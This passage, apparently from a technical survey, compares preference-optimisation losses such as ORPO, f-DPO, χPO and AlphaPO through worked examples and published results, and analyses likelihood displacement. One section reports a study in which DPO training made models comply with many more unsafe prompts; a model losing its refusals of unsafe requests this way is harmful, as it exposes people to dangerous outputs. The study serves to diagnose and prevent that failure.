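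On the first pair before training, the alignment term is 1.20 + 0.46 = 1.66. Wang and colleagues write the formula with the probability of the whole response, but Gorbatovski and colleagues class ASFT among the methods that divide by length. It could hardly work without that division, because the penalty on the rejected response would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and training would in effect ignore that response.

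Wang and colleagues argue for ASFT by comparing its gradients with those of pairwise losses. They write the pairwise loss as a function of two probabilities, x₁ for the chosen response and x₂ for the rejected one, and find that its slope with respect to x₂ is x₁/x₂ times as steep as its slope with respect to x₁. They conclude that once the chosen response is more probable, pairwise methods lower the probability of the rejected response faster than they raise that of the chosen one. ASFT's slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are −1/x₁ and 1/(1 − x₂), which become equal in size as x₁ approaches one and x₂ approaches zero. They consider this more balanced.

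But training changes x₁ and x₂ only through the model's parameters. A slope with respect to a probability looks steep when the probability is small, because a small absolute change is then a large relative one. In terms of log-probabilities, the pairwise loss pushes the two responses equally hard in opposite directions. ASFT pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 1 and the rejected one down with a strength equal to its odds, p_l/(1 − p_l). For the first pair, those odds are 0.58 before training and would be 0.11 if the rejected response's p fell to 0.1. ASFT therefore pushes a rejected response down less as it becomes unlikely, but it does so whether or not the chosen response is ahead, and its push on the chosen response stays the same throughout.

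The same algebra connects ASFT to ORPO. The probability that ORPO maximises is σ(s_w − s_l) = OR/(1 + OR). Writing out the odds gives

p_w(1 − p_l) / [p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w)]

and taking the negative log gives

−log p_w − log(1 − p_l) + log[p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w)]

The first two terms are ASFT's alignment term. The expression in square brackets is the probability that exactly one of two independent events happens, if their probabilities are p_w and p_l. It can't exceed one, so its log is never positive, and ORPO's loss is never higher than ASFT's for the same λ. Gorbatovski and colleagues add the condition that p_w + p_l is at most one, but the bound holds without it. On the first pair before training, the three terms are 1.20, 0.46 and −0.80, which sum to the 0.85 found earlier.

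Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude from this that minimising ASFT's loss automatically minimises ORPO's. That is true in the limit where both alignment terms reach zero, but a step that lowers an upper bound doesn't always lower the quantity it bounds. If p_w rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while p_l rises from 0.01 to 0.05, ASFT's alignment term falls from 2.31 to 1.66, but ORPO's rises from 0.09 to 0.19 because the odds ratio drops from 11 to 4.75. Such a case is plausible, since Hong and colleagues observed both responses becoming more likely during SFT.

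The other conclusion is that the separate SFT term may be redundant, since both alignment terms already contain −log p_w. This is straightforward for ASFT, but for ORPO the third term also depends on p_w and cancels part of the effect. ORPO's alignment term pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 0.82 on the first pair, compared with 1 for SFT, but with only 0.06 if the chosen response has a p of 0.9 and the rejected one 0.05. Like CPO's preference term, it also allows both likelihoods to fall, so it can't be relied on to teach the model the data as SFT does. Gorbatovski and colleagues' proposal doesn't require it to, because they run SFT as a separate stage before training on the alignment term with an added β, which improved both methods.

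### The original results

Hong and colleagues reported raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) scored 0.11 per cent after SFT, 0.78 after SFT and DPO, and 6.35 after ORPO. Llama 2 7B scored 9.44 with ORPO, ahead of Meta's 7B (4.96) and 13B (7.70) chat versions. Mistral 7B scored 11.33 with ORPO, and 12.20 when trained on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, compared with 10.99 for the DPO-trained Zephyr. Each Mistral score has a standard error of about one point, so neither clearly beats Zephyr.

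The DPO baselines were weak. Hong and colleagues' own run of SFT and DPO on Llama 2 produced text they could not evaluate, which suggests a fault in the training rather than a limit of the method. They fixed β at 0.1 for every DPO run but varied ORPO's λ by model, using 0.25 on Phi-2, 0.2 on Llama 2 and 0.1 on Mistral. Their DPO learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, was at least five times the rates that Gorbatovski and colleagues later found best for DPO on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

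On smaller OPT models, where DPO did train properly, ORPO's advantage depended on size. A reward model trained on the same preference data compared the two methods' responses, and ORPO won these shares:

| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

Hong and colleagues read this as a trend in favour of ORPO at larger scales. But they tested only three model sizes and one DPO setting, so they can't rule out that DPO's β or learning rate suited the larger model less well.

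ORPO also produced more similar responses to the same prompt than DPO did. Hong and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts and measured the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. On Phi-2, the average was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO. Responses to different prompts were less similar with ORPO, at 0.52 against 0.60, so its responses seem to depend more on the prompt. The SFT term could explain the narrower range of responses to each prompt as easily as the log-odds could.

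The effect of training on the response probabilities depended on λ. On Mistral 7B with λ = 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones did not become less likely. With λ = 0.5, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With λ = 1, both became less likely, as in the first worked pair. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions, the model trained with λ = 1 did worse than the λ = 0.1 model on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on role-play, humanities and science questions.

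The two Mistral-based ORPO models, the best known, are a weak test of the odds ratio. At λ = 0.1, the full loss on the first worked pair pushes the chosen response's average log-likelihood up with a strength of 1.08 and the rejected response's down with a strength of 0.09. With a probability ratio at β = 1 instead, the strengths would be 1.05 and 0.05. With either ratio, nearly all of the training signal comes from SFT on the chosen responses.

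## Other functions of the likelihood

ORPO applies a new function to the average log-likelihood, and DPO's score can be changed in a similar way. The score uses the logarithm of the ratio u = πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x) because DPO uses KL divergence as the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A different penalty gives a different function of u.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derive these scores for f-divergences, a family of distances between probability distributions. Each one uses a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the reference model's responses:

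D_f(π, πref) = E[f(u)], with y drawn from πref

Setting f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, the usual RLHF penalty, while f(u) = −log u gives forward KL, with the policy and the reference model swapped.

### From a divergence to a score

For one prompt, the objective is the sum over responses of πref(y|x) × [u × r(x, y) − β f(u)]. The policy's probabilities must sum to one and none may be negative. The standard way to handle such constraints is to add a multiplier for each, here λ for the sum and μ(y) ≥ 0 for each response. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to u is zero:

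r(x, y) − β f′(u) − λ + μ(y) = 0

The multiplier μ(y) is zero for any response with positive probability. If all responses have positive probability, then r(x, y) = β f′(u) + λ. Since λ is the same for every response to the prompt, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, just as β log Z(x) does in DPO. The score is therefore f′(u), which f-DPO uses in the usual logistic loss.

Wang and colleagues' proof requires the reference model to assign every response a nonzero probability, and f′ to be invertible and undefined at u = 0. For the divergences they use, f′ falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so the optimal policy also assigns every response a nonzero probability.

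The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)², fails this condition because f′(0) is only −1. In the earlier example, where three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy under this divergence at β = 0.5 gives them probabilities of 0, 0.36 and 0.64. The scaled scores of the first two responses are then −0.5 and 0.1. These differ by 0.6, but the rewards differ by 1, so fitting this score to the preferences would lead to the wrong policy.

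The table applies four valid scores to the worked pairs after training. It leaves out β and any constants that cancel. The slope is the rate at which the score changes as log πθ(y|x) increases.

| Divergence | Score | Slope | First pair, chosen and rejected | First pair, gap | Second pair, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log u | 1 | −1 and −6 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 1/(1 + u) | −0.6 and −5.3 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
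| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2(1 − 1/√u) | 1/√u | −1.3 and −38.2 | 36.9 | 1.7 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 1/u | −2.7 and −403.4 | 401 | 2.1 |

The α-divergence score is (1 − u^(−α))/α for α between 0 and 1. It approaches log u as α falls to 0, and at α = 1 it equals the forward KL score apart from a constant.

### What a steep score does to training

On the first pair, the rejected response is about 400 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, so its forward KL score has a slope of about 400. The pair's gradient weight shrinks as the gap grows, so the update is not 400 times larger. With β = 0.1, the scaled gap is 40 and the weight is practically zero.

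The downward push on the rejected response is β times the weight times the slope. Suppose the chosen response keeps its reference probability while the rejected one becomes less likely. Under forward KL, the push grows from 0.05 at the start to 0.26 when the rejected response's log-ratio is −3, then drops to 0.03 at −4, so the rejected response's probability falls faster at first and then abruptly stops falling. Under DPO, the push shrinks slowly from 0.05 to 0.04 over the same range.

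The more serious problem arises when the chosen response has a lower log-ratio than the rejected one. If the log-ratios were −6 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, the upward push on the chosen response would be 40 under forward KL and 0.06 under DPO. A single such pair could dominate a batch unless the developer limits the size of the gradient. Long responses make this worse, because 1/u exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number once the log-ratio falls below about −89. A 305-token response reaches that point if its tokens lose an average of 0.3 in log-probability.

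Forward KL is appealing because it preserves variety. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are 0.12, 0.13 and 0.75, compared with 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80 for reverse KL. The worst response is therefore three times as likely under forward KL, which is desirable only if unlikely responses are useful alternatives rather than bad answers.

Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off by training Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and sampling 25 responses to each test prompt. Distinct-2, in the last column, is the share of two-word sequences that are different from one another.

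| Divergence | Alignment accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Jensen-Shannon nearly matches DPO in both accuracy and variety, as expected from its score, while forward KL produces more varied outputs but is much less accurate. Its accuracy of 54.3 per cent is close to chance, so its outputs may be varied partly because the model learned little from the preferences. The training configuration came from the original DPO experiments, and a setting that suits log u may not suit −1/u.

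In a second experiment, on film reviews, f-DPO achieved higher reward than PPO for a given divergence from the reference model. PPO was a weak baseline with the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties because they made its training unstable.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a small divergence limits how much fine-tuning can harm calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For KL, the calibration error can grow by at most the average of 2√(2 × KL). This error can't exceed one, so the bound rules nothing out once the KL reaches 0.125 on every prompt. The KL in Song and colleagues' DPO run was far higher than that.

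### χPO and responses that become much more likely

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, choose a score to prevent over-optimisation. Their method, χPO, combines the chi-squared and KL penalties:

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, which gives the score f′(u) = u + log u

The KL term meets the condition that chi-squared alone does not meet, and any positive weight on it is enough for their guarantee. The only other change from DPO is that the scaled gap is clipped to a fixed range.

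χPO's score is close to DPO's when u is small, but the linear term dominates when u is large. A response that has become 100 times as likely as under the reference model has a score of 4.6 in DPO and 104.6 in χPO, so χPO needs a much smaller rise in probability to fit the same preference. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer the chosen response, β is 0.1 and the rejected response keeps its reference probability. The chosen response is then about a million times as likely as under the reference model at DPO's optimum, and 12 times as likely at χPO's.

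This restraint applies only to increases in probability. If the chosen response keeps its probability, the rejected response's log-ratio must fall to −13.9 in DPO and −12.9 in χPO. On the first worked pair, where both responses become less likely, χPO's gap is 5.4 and DPO's is 5. The linear term protects against probability collecting on a few responses, but it does little to stop the training responses from becoming less likely.

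Huang and colleagues give an example of the failure they want to prevent. A reference model assigns probability 0.5 to a mediocre response (reward 0.5), 0.05 each to a good response (reward 1) and a bad one (reward 0), and the remaining 0.40 to another response with reward 0. A dataset of ten pairs can easily contain neither of the two rare responses, and then nothing in the data distinguishes the good one from the bad one. At β = 0.2, if the learner guesses wrongly and swaps their rewards, DPO's policy gives the bad response a probability of 0.53, and the average reward falls from the reference model's 0.30 to 0.22. χPO's policy gives the bad response 0.15 and raises the average reward to 0.36.

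A better β would narrow this difference, since DPO reaches 0.34 when β is about 0.55. But Huang and colleagues show that even with the best β for each method, the rates at which the two improve with more data differ exponentially in this example.

### What χPO guarantees

Their general theorem measures how well the data cover a policy π by

C(π) = E[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)], with y drawn from π

With n preference pairs and a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most a constant times

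V × e^(2R) × √(C(π*) × log(|Π|/δ) / n)

R is the maximum reward, V bounds the implicit reward gaps, |Π| is the number of policies that the model can represent, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Only the comparison policy has to be well covered, whereas guarantees for DPO, such as Song and colleagues' theorem, require good coverage of every policy that training might produce.

For language models, the guarantee is most useful when the comparison policy stays close to the reference model. A policy that draws four responses from the reference model and keeps the best has C of at most 4. For a policy that always gives the same response, C can be in the billions, as in DPO's guarantee. The factor e^(2R) is large unless rewards have a narrow range. The best β depends on C(π*), which a developer doesn't know.

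The theorem also assumes that the reference model generated the responses, that the model being trained can represent χPO's optimum, and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that, without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee in general. They also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO does not achieve it unless the set of possible policies has a convexity property that language models lack.

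Their experiment used Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds. These are win rates against a baseline:

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

In the first row, which uses the standard setting, the difference is smaller than the standard errors. χPO's advantage is that it still works when the developer trains for too long or sets β too low. However, the same β isn't equally strong in the two methods, because χPO applies it to two penalties. The clip could also explain some of the stability, since it removes the gradient from any pair whose gap is outside the range. The table is good evidence that χPO is easier to tune than DPO, but not that it produces better summaries once both are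 tuned.

### AlphaPO

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, change the function in SimPO instead. (The method is unrelated to AlphaDPO, which changes the margin.) Their score, including β, is

(β/α) × (1 − πθ(y|x)^(−α/|y|)) = β × (1 − p^(−α))/α

where p is again the exponential of the average log-likelihood. This is the α-divergence score with p in place of u. When α is close to zero, p^(−α) is approximately 1 − α log p, so the score becomes β log p, which is SimPO's. At α = 1 it is β(1 − 1/p), and at α = −1 it is β(p − 1).

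The objective contains no reference model or divergence, so α can take any value. The score also avoids f-DPO's extreme values, because p is a typical token probability and not a ratio between two whole responses. On the first worked pair after training, the α = 1 scores with β = 1 are −2.5 and −2.2, while the forward KL scores are −2.7 and −403.

The slope of the score with respect to the average log-likelihood is β × p^(−α). A positive α makes the slope steeper for unlikely responses, which is the reverse of ORPO's log-odds. But α also changes the score gap, and through it the pair's weight. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with average log-likelihoods of −1 and −2. With β = 1 and no margin, the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one are:

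| α | Chosen response likelier: up, down | Rejected response likelier: up, down |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.07, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| 0 (SimPO) | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.24, 0.31 | 1.34, 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.03, 0.07 | 7.32, 2.69 |
| 2 | 0.00, 0.00 | 54.60, 7.39 |

A moderately positive α shifts training towards pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order and, within those pairs, towards making the chosen response more likely. With a large positive α, correctly ranked pairs have almost no effect on training, and a few badly misranked ones could dominate it. A very negative α weakens the gradient for every pair. Gupta and colleagues prove that the gradient for correctly ranked pairs vanishes at both extremes, which limits how far training can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

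For their experiments, they had each model write five new responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model, either PairRM or the stronger ArmoRM, then picked the best and worst. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Model and labels | DPO | SimPO | AlphaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM | 39.18 | 42.05 | 45.37 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM | 47.19 | 51.66 | 53.01 |
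| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, ArmoRM | 67.83 | 73.72 | 74.13 |

AlphaPO's main claim is a relative gain of 7 to 10 per cent over SimPO and 15 to 50 per cent over DPO, on Llama 3 and Mistral 7B with PairRM labels. With ArmoRM labels, the gain over SimPO is only 1.4 points on Llama and 0.4 on Gemma. On Gemma, AlphaPO had a slightly lower raw win rate than SimPO and scored below DPO on Arena-Hard.

A slightly positive α worked best, and performance fell on either side of it. For f-DPO, however, Wang and colleagues had found that α = 0 was the most accurate setting. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to length normalisation, which is plausible because it keeps the slopes much smaller. But they tuned α separately for each model, and SimPO has no such setting, so some of AlphaPO's smaller leads may come from the extra search.

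### New scores and new losses

Some generalisations of DPO leave its score unchanged. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, treat preference training as estimating a ratio. The odds that raters prefer the rejected response are (1 − q)/q, where q is the share who prefer the chosen one. The model's estimate of these odds is

R = exp(−β × (s_w − s_l))

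where s is DPO's log-ratio. Their method, Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), fits R to the true odds using a Bregman divergence, a measure of error built from a convex function h. Different choices of h give different losses. One gives log(1 + R), which is the DPO loss, and another gives R + log R.

On the first worked pair with β = 0.1, R is 0.61. The DPO loss is 0.47, as before, and the alternative loss is 0.11. Their slopes with respect to the scaled gap are 0.38 and 1.61 in size. As the gap grows, the size of DPO's slope approaches zero and the alternative's approaches one, so the alternative keeps widening the gap on pairs where DPO has almost no effect. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, however, both losses lead to the same policy, because both are lowest when R equals the true odds.

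BPO is therefore a new family of losses for DPO's existing score. Kim and colleagues report that it improved both win rate and variety over DPO on dialogue with Pythia 2.8B, and reached a length-controlled win rate of 55.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B Instruct. These gains are evidence about how to weight pairs, not about which function of the likelihood to use. Kim and colleagues also say that f-DPO does not preserve DPO's optimal policy. That is correct, but f-DPO changes the penalty on purpose, so its optimum should differ.

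*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) presents Opal, a tool that either reduces two objectives to the same standard form or produces an example on which they differ. The paper concludes that much of the apparent variety in preference optimisation comes from rephrasing a few underlying objectives. Among the methods here, f-DPO with reverse KL is equivalent to DPO, and AlphaPO at α = 0 is equivalent to SimPO. Forward KL, χPO and AlphaPO with any other α are new scores, because no single choice of β can turn their gaps into those of DPO or SimPO on every pair.

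*InSPO* (2025) changes the probability that goes into the function, not the function itself. It conditions each response's likelihood on the other response in the pair as well as the prompt. This can be combined with any of the scores. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised length-controlled win rates by 0.6 to 8.5 points across DPO, IPO, SimPO and related methods. IPO gained the most on Mistral Instruct, but only 2.1 points on Llama 3 Instruct. The order of the methods stayed much the same, with the SimPO version ahead, so the extra context seems to add to the effect of the score without replacing it. However, a user's prompt normally comes without a second response, so ordinary generation does not use the conditional likelihood that InSPO trains.

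## How each score moves the chosen and rejected likelihoods

On the first worked pair, the chosen response's log-likelihood falls from −24 to −25 while DPO's score gap grows to 5. The policy is then 37 per cent as likely to write the better response as it was before training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, where the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses falls as the preference loss falls.

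Any loss that depends only on the gap between two scores allows the chosen response's likelihood to fall, because subtracting the same amount from both scores changes neither the gap nor the loss. DPO's loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-likelihood had risen to −19 and the rejected one's had stayed at −40. The reference model doesn't prevent this, since its log-likelihoods are constants. Averaging log-likelihoods over tokens or using log-odds doesn't prevent it either. For example, SimPO's loss stays the same if the average log-likelihood per token falls by 0.5 for both responses.

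### The weight on each response

For every loss in this family, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

d_w × ∇ log πθ(y_w|x) − d_l × ∇ log πθ(y_l|x)

The weights d_w and d_l measure how strongly the loss pushes the chosen response's likelihood up and the rejected response's likelihood down. In a pairwise loss, each is the pair's gradient weight multiplied by the slope of that response's score with respect to its log-likelihood. Both share the same gradient weight, so their ratio depends only on the slopes. In the table, n is the number of tokens in the response and p is the exponential of its average log-likelihood. The last two columns give d_w/d_l before training.

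| Score | Slope | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summed log-likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average log-likelihood | 1/n | 2 | 1 |
| Log-odds | 1/n × 1/(1 − p) | 1.81 | 0.94 |

Neither response dominates under the reference log-ratio or the summed log-likelihood. Averaging favours the shorter response, which is the chosen one in the first pair. Log-odds also favours the shorter response, but when the lengths are equal it favours the one that is more likely per token, which is the rejected one in the second pair.

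### Gradient entanglement

The weights alone don't determine which way the likelihoods move, because both responses depend on the same parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. A small step with learning rate η changes the log-likelihoods by approximately

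chosen: η × (d_w‖g_w‖² − d_l⟨g_w, g_l⟩)

rejected: η × (d_w⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − d_l‖g_l‖²)

The inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is positive when raising the likelihood of one response also raises the other's. In that case, lowering the rejected response's likelihood also lowers the chosen one's.

Suppose ‖g_w‖² is 4, ‖g_l‖² is 11 and the inner product is 5. With η = 1 and both weights equal to 1, the chosen response changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 11 = −6, as in the first worked pair. The average log-likelihood would raise d_w to 2, making the changes +3 and −1. The log-odds ratio would raise it to 1.81, making them +2.2 and −1.9. Either length-normalised score would therefore avoid displacement here. But if the chosen response were the longer one and the gradients stayed the same, averaging would halve d_w and the chosen response would fall by 3.

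With equal weights, the chosen response becomes more likely only if the inner product is smaller than ‖g_w‖². Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, so both likelihoods often fall. When the chosen response has the larger gradient, both likelihoods can rise, which is a problem if the rejected response is unsafe.

One study trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarise Reddit posts with a range of losses. Under DPO, the log-likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall. Their per-token averages also tended to fall under SimPO and a length-averaged version of IPO, so dividing by length doesn't reliably prevent the chosen response from becoming less likely. The chosen response became more likely with CPO, SLiC-HF, RRHF and DPOP, which all include a separate term that encourages this.

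A smaller experiment shows which tokens cause the problem. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with correct and incorrect labels as the chosen and rejected responses. When each response was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. When the same words followed in both responses, the chosen one became less likely, and it fell further as the shared ending got longer. The gradients of the two contrasting words pointed in opposite directions, while those of the identical words were closely aligned. The theory explains this pattern better than it predicts individual runs, since Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the measured gradients satisfied their condition even in the runs where the chosen response became less likely. They suspect that the small-step approximation was too loose.

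*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. Its regulariser kept the chosen likelihoods nearly constant under DPO. Under SimPO, it greatly reduced the rejected likelihoods without lowering the chosen ones.

### Similar responses

Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen response must become likelier when both responses are single tokens, but they assume that training changes only the output layer and that the model starts with equal probabilities for a set of candidate tokens. Razin and colleagues found the opposite when they trained whole models. They used statements from the Persona dataset, which asks whether the model agrees with each one, and ran DPO on one prompt at a time with single-token chosen and rejected answers. The chosen token's probability fell in every run, by 0.21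 to 0.96 at its lowest point. In OLMo 1B, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

This happens because training also moves the hidden embedding, the vector from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. If this embedding were a single number for agreement, "Yes" might have a coefficient of +1, "No" −1 and "Never" −2. Raising "No" relative to "Never" would then mean increasing the number. An increase of 1 would change each token's logit (the value that the model converts into a probability) by its coefficient. If "No" started at 0.85, "Yes" at 0.10 and "Never" at 0.05, they would end at 0.53, 0.46 and 0.01. The gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" would grow as intended, but "No" would lose probability to "Yes", the opposite answer.

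For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each response. The CHES score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with embeddings in place of gradients, and a higher score predicts more displacement. In a test of this prediction, UltraFeedback pairs were ranked by CHES, and a separate model was trained on each of five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The order of the groups by CHES exactly matched their order by how far the likelihood of the chosen responses fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, that likelihood rose.

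Edit distance, which earlier work had proposed as a predictor, did not identify the harmful groups. This is consistent with the sentiment experiment, because the sentiment labels differed by one word, whereas UltraFeedback responses come from different models and are rarely near-copies.

CHES also depends on response length. Nearly all inner products between embeddings are positive in current models, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. If every token had the same embedding with norm 1, the first worked pair, with 20 chosen tokens and 40 rejected, would have a CHES of 20 × 40 − 20² = 400. Swapping the lengths would give −800. The pairs most prone to displacement are therefore often those where averaging gives the chosen response more weight than the rejected one.

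Displacement can sharply reduce how often a model refuses unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct each write two responses to unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model marked refusals as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused often, so for more than 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

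Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES, which tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, raised refusals further. The experiment is a severe case because most pairs offered a choice between two acceptable answers, which a developer could see in the data before training.

### The disentanglement band

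Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, turn the analysis of gradients into a condition on the weights. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between g_w and g_l, which is usually positive in fine-tuning. A step makes the rejected response less likely, or leaves it unchanged, without lowering the chosen one when

ρ × ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/ρ) × ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖

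They call this range the disentanglement band. The likelihoods of both responses fall when the ratio is below the band and rise when it is above. In the numerical example, ρ is 0.75 and the band runs from 1.25 to 2.2. DPO's ratio of 1 lies below the band, while the ratios for the average log-likelihood (2) and the log-odds (1.81) lie inside it. The band narrows as the gradients become more alike, and shrinks to a single point at ρ = 1.

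On a log scale, the centre of the band is r* = ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, so a ratio there leaves the most room for fluctuations. If gradient norms grew in proportion to the number of tokens, SimPO's ratio would be exactly r*. But the gradients of different tokens partly cancel, so dividing by the full length probably overcorrects in many pairs.

Their correction, reward calibration, multiplies d_w by √(r*/r) and divides d_l by the same factor, where r is the loss's own ratio. This changes the gradients but not the loss value. In the example, the weights become 1.29 and 0.78, the chosen response rises by 1.3 and the rejected one falls by 2.1. The gap grows by 3.4, compared with 5 for the uncorrected step, so keeping the chosen response from falling slows the separation. Yuan and colleagues had proposed nearly the same correction, dividing each gradient by its length.

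Measuring both gradients in full would take a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues measure them only in the output layer or the last trained adapter, and smooth the ratios with a running average. On Mistral 7B, training time rose from about 11 to 11.4 hours. Because of the smoothing, calibration centres the average step rather than every pair.

On Pythia 2.8B, DPO and IPO often lowered the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses, while CPO tended to raise both. With calibration, the chosen response's likelihood more often held steady while the rejected one's fell. The effect on the finished models is less clear. The table gives averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning after training on UltraFeedback. DIL-BCE and DDRO are pointwise losses on the reference log-ratio.

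| Loss | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, calibrated | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

The gain of 12 points for DPO on Mistral is hard to trust. The uncalibrated DPO and DDRO models have identical scores on three of the six tests, including 22.70 per cent on ARC, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give about 25. This suggests both models had collapsed. But the DPO model also solved 37.60 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems, as many as the models that showed no sign of collapse, so the evaluation may contain an error. Most other differences are well within the sampling error of the individual tests.

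The calibrated Mistral models all score between 36.2 and 36.5. One reason may be that calibration replaces each loss's own balance with r*, so the losses differ mainly in how much weight they give each pair. Another possible reason is that the policies barely changed during training. The learning rate for Mistral was 3 × 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times lower than for Pythia 2.8B, although both runs trained adapters.

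The best evidence that calibration helps in practice comes from Pythia 2.8B. It raised DPO's ARC score from 34.0 to 37.1 and SimPO's from 32.6 to 37.0, though it lowered CPO's score on MMLU-Pro. On AlpacaEval 2, the calibrated DPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 70.6 per cent against its baseline, compared with 51.4 per cent for DIL-BCE, which already kept the chosen and rejected responses more separate.

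### Supporting the chosen response

An SFT term adds its coefficient λ to d_w and doesn't change d_l. DPO with β = 0.1 starts with both weights at 0.05, so in the numerical example any λ between about 0.013 and 0.06 would put the ratio inside the band. A fixed λ doesn't keep the ratio there, because DPO's weights shrink as the gap grows. With the same gradients and a gap of 50, any λ above 0.0008 would be too large. CPO's SFT term has a coefficient of 1, which makes d_w about 60 times d_l on the first worked pair before training. This is consistent with CPO's tendency to raise the likelihoods of both responses.

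DPOP applies extra pressure only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. With s for the reference log-ratio, Yuan and colleagues give its loss as

−log σ(β(s_w − s_l) − λ × max(0, −s_w))

On the first worked pair, s_w is −1 after training. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the penalty of 0.5 cancels the scaled gap of 0.5, so the loss returns to 0.69. While s_w is negative, d_w is six times d_l. Once s_w is positive, the two are equal again. The penalty discourages displacement but does not rule it out. If the rejected response's log-ratio fell to −20 while the chosen one's stayed at −1, the loss would still drop to 0.22.

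*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the score itself, by replacing the KL penalty with a nonconvex one. The score f′(u) then no longer rises with u everywhere, so over some range of u, making a rejected response less likely doesn't lower its score.

### Pointwise losses and the meaning of zero

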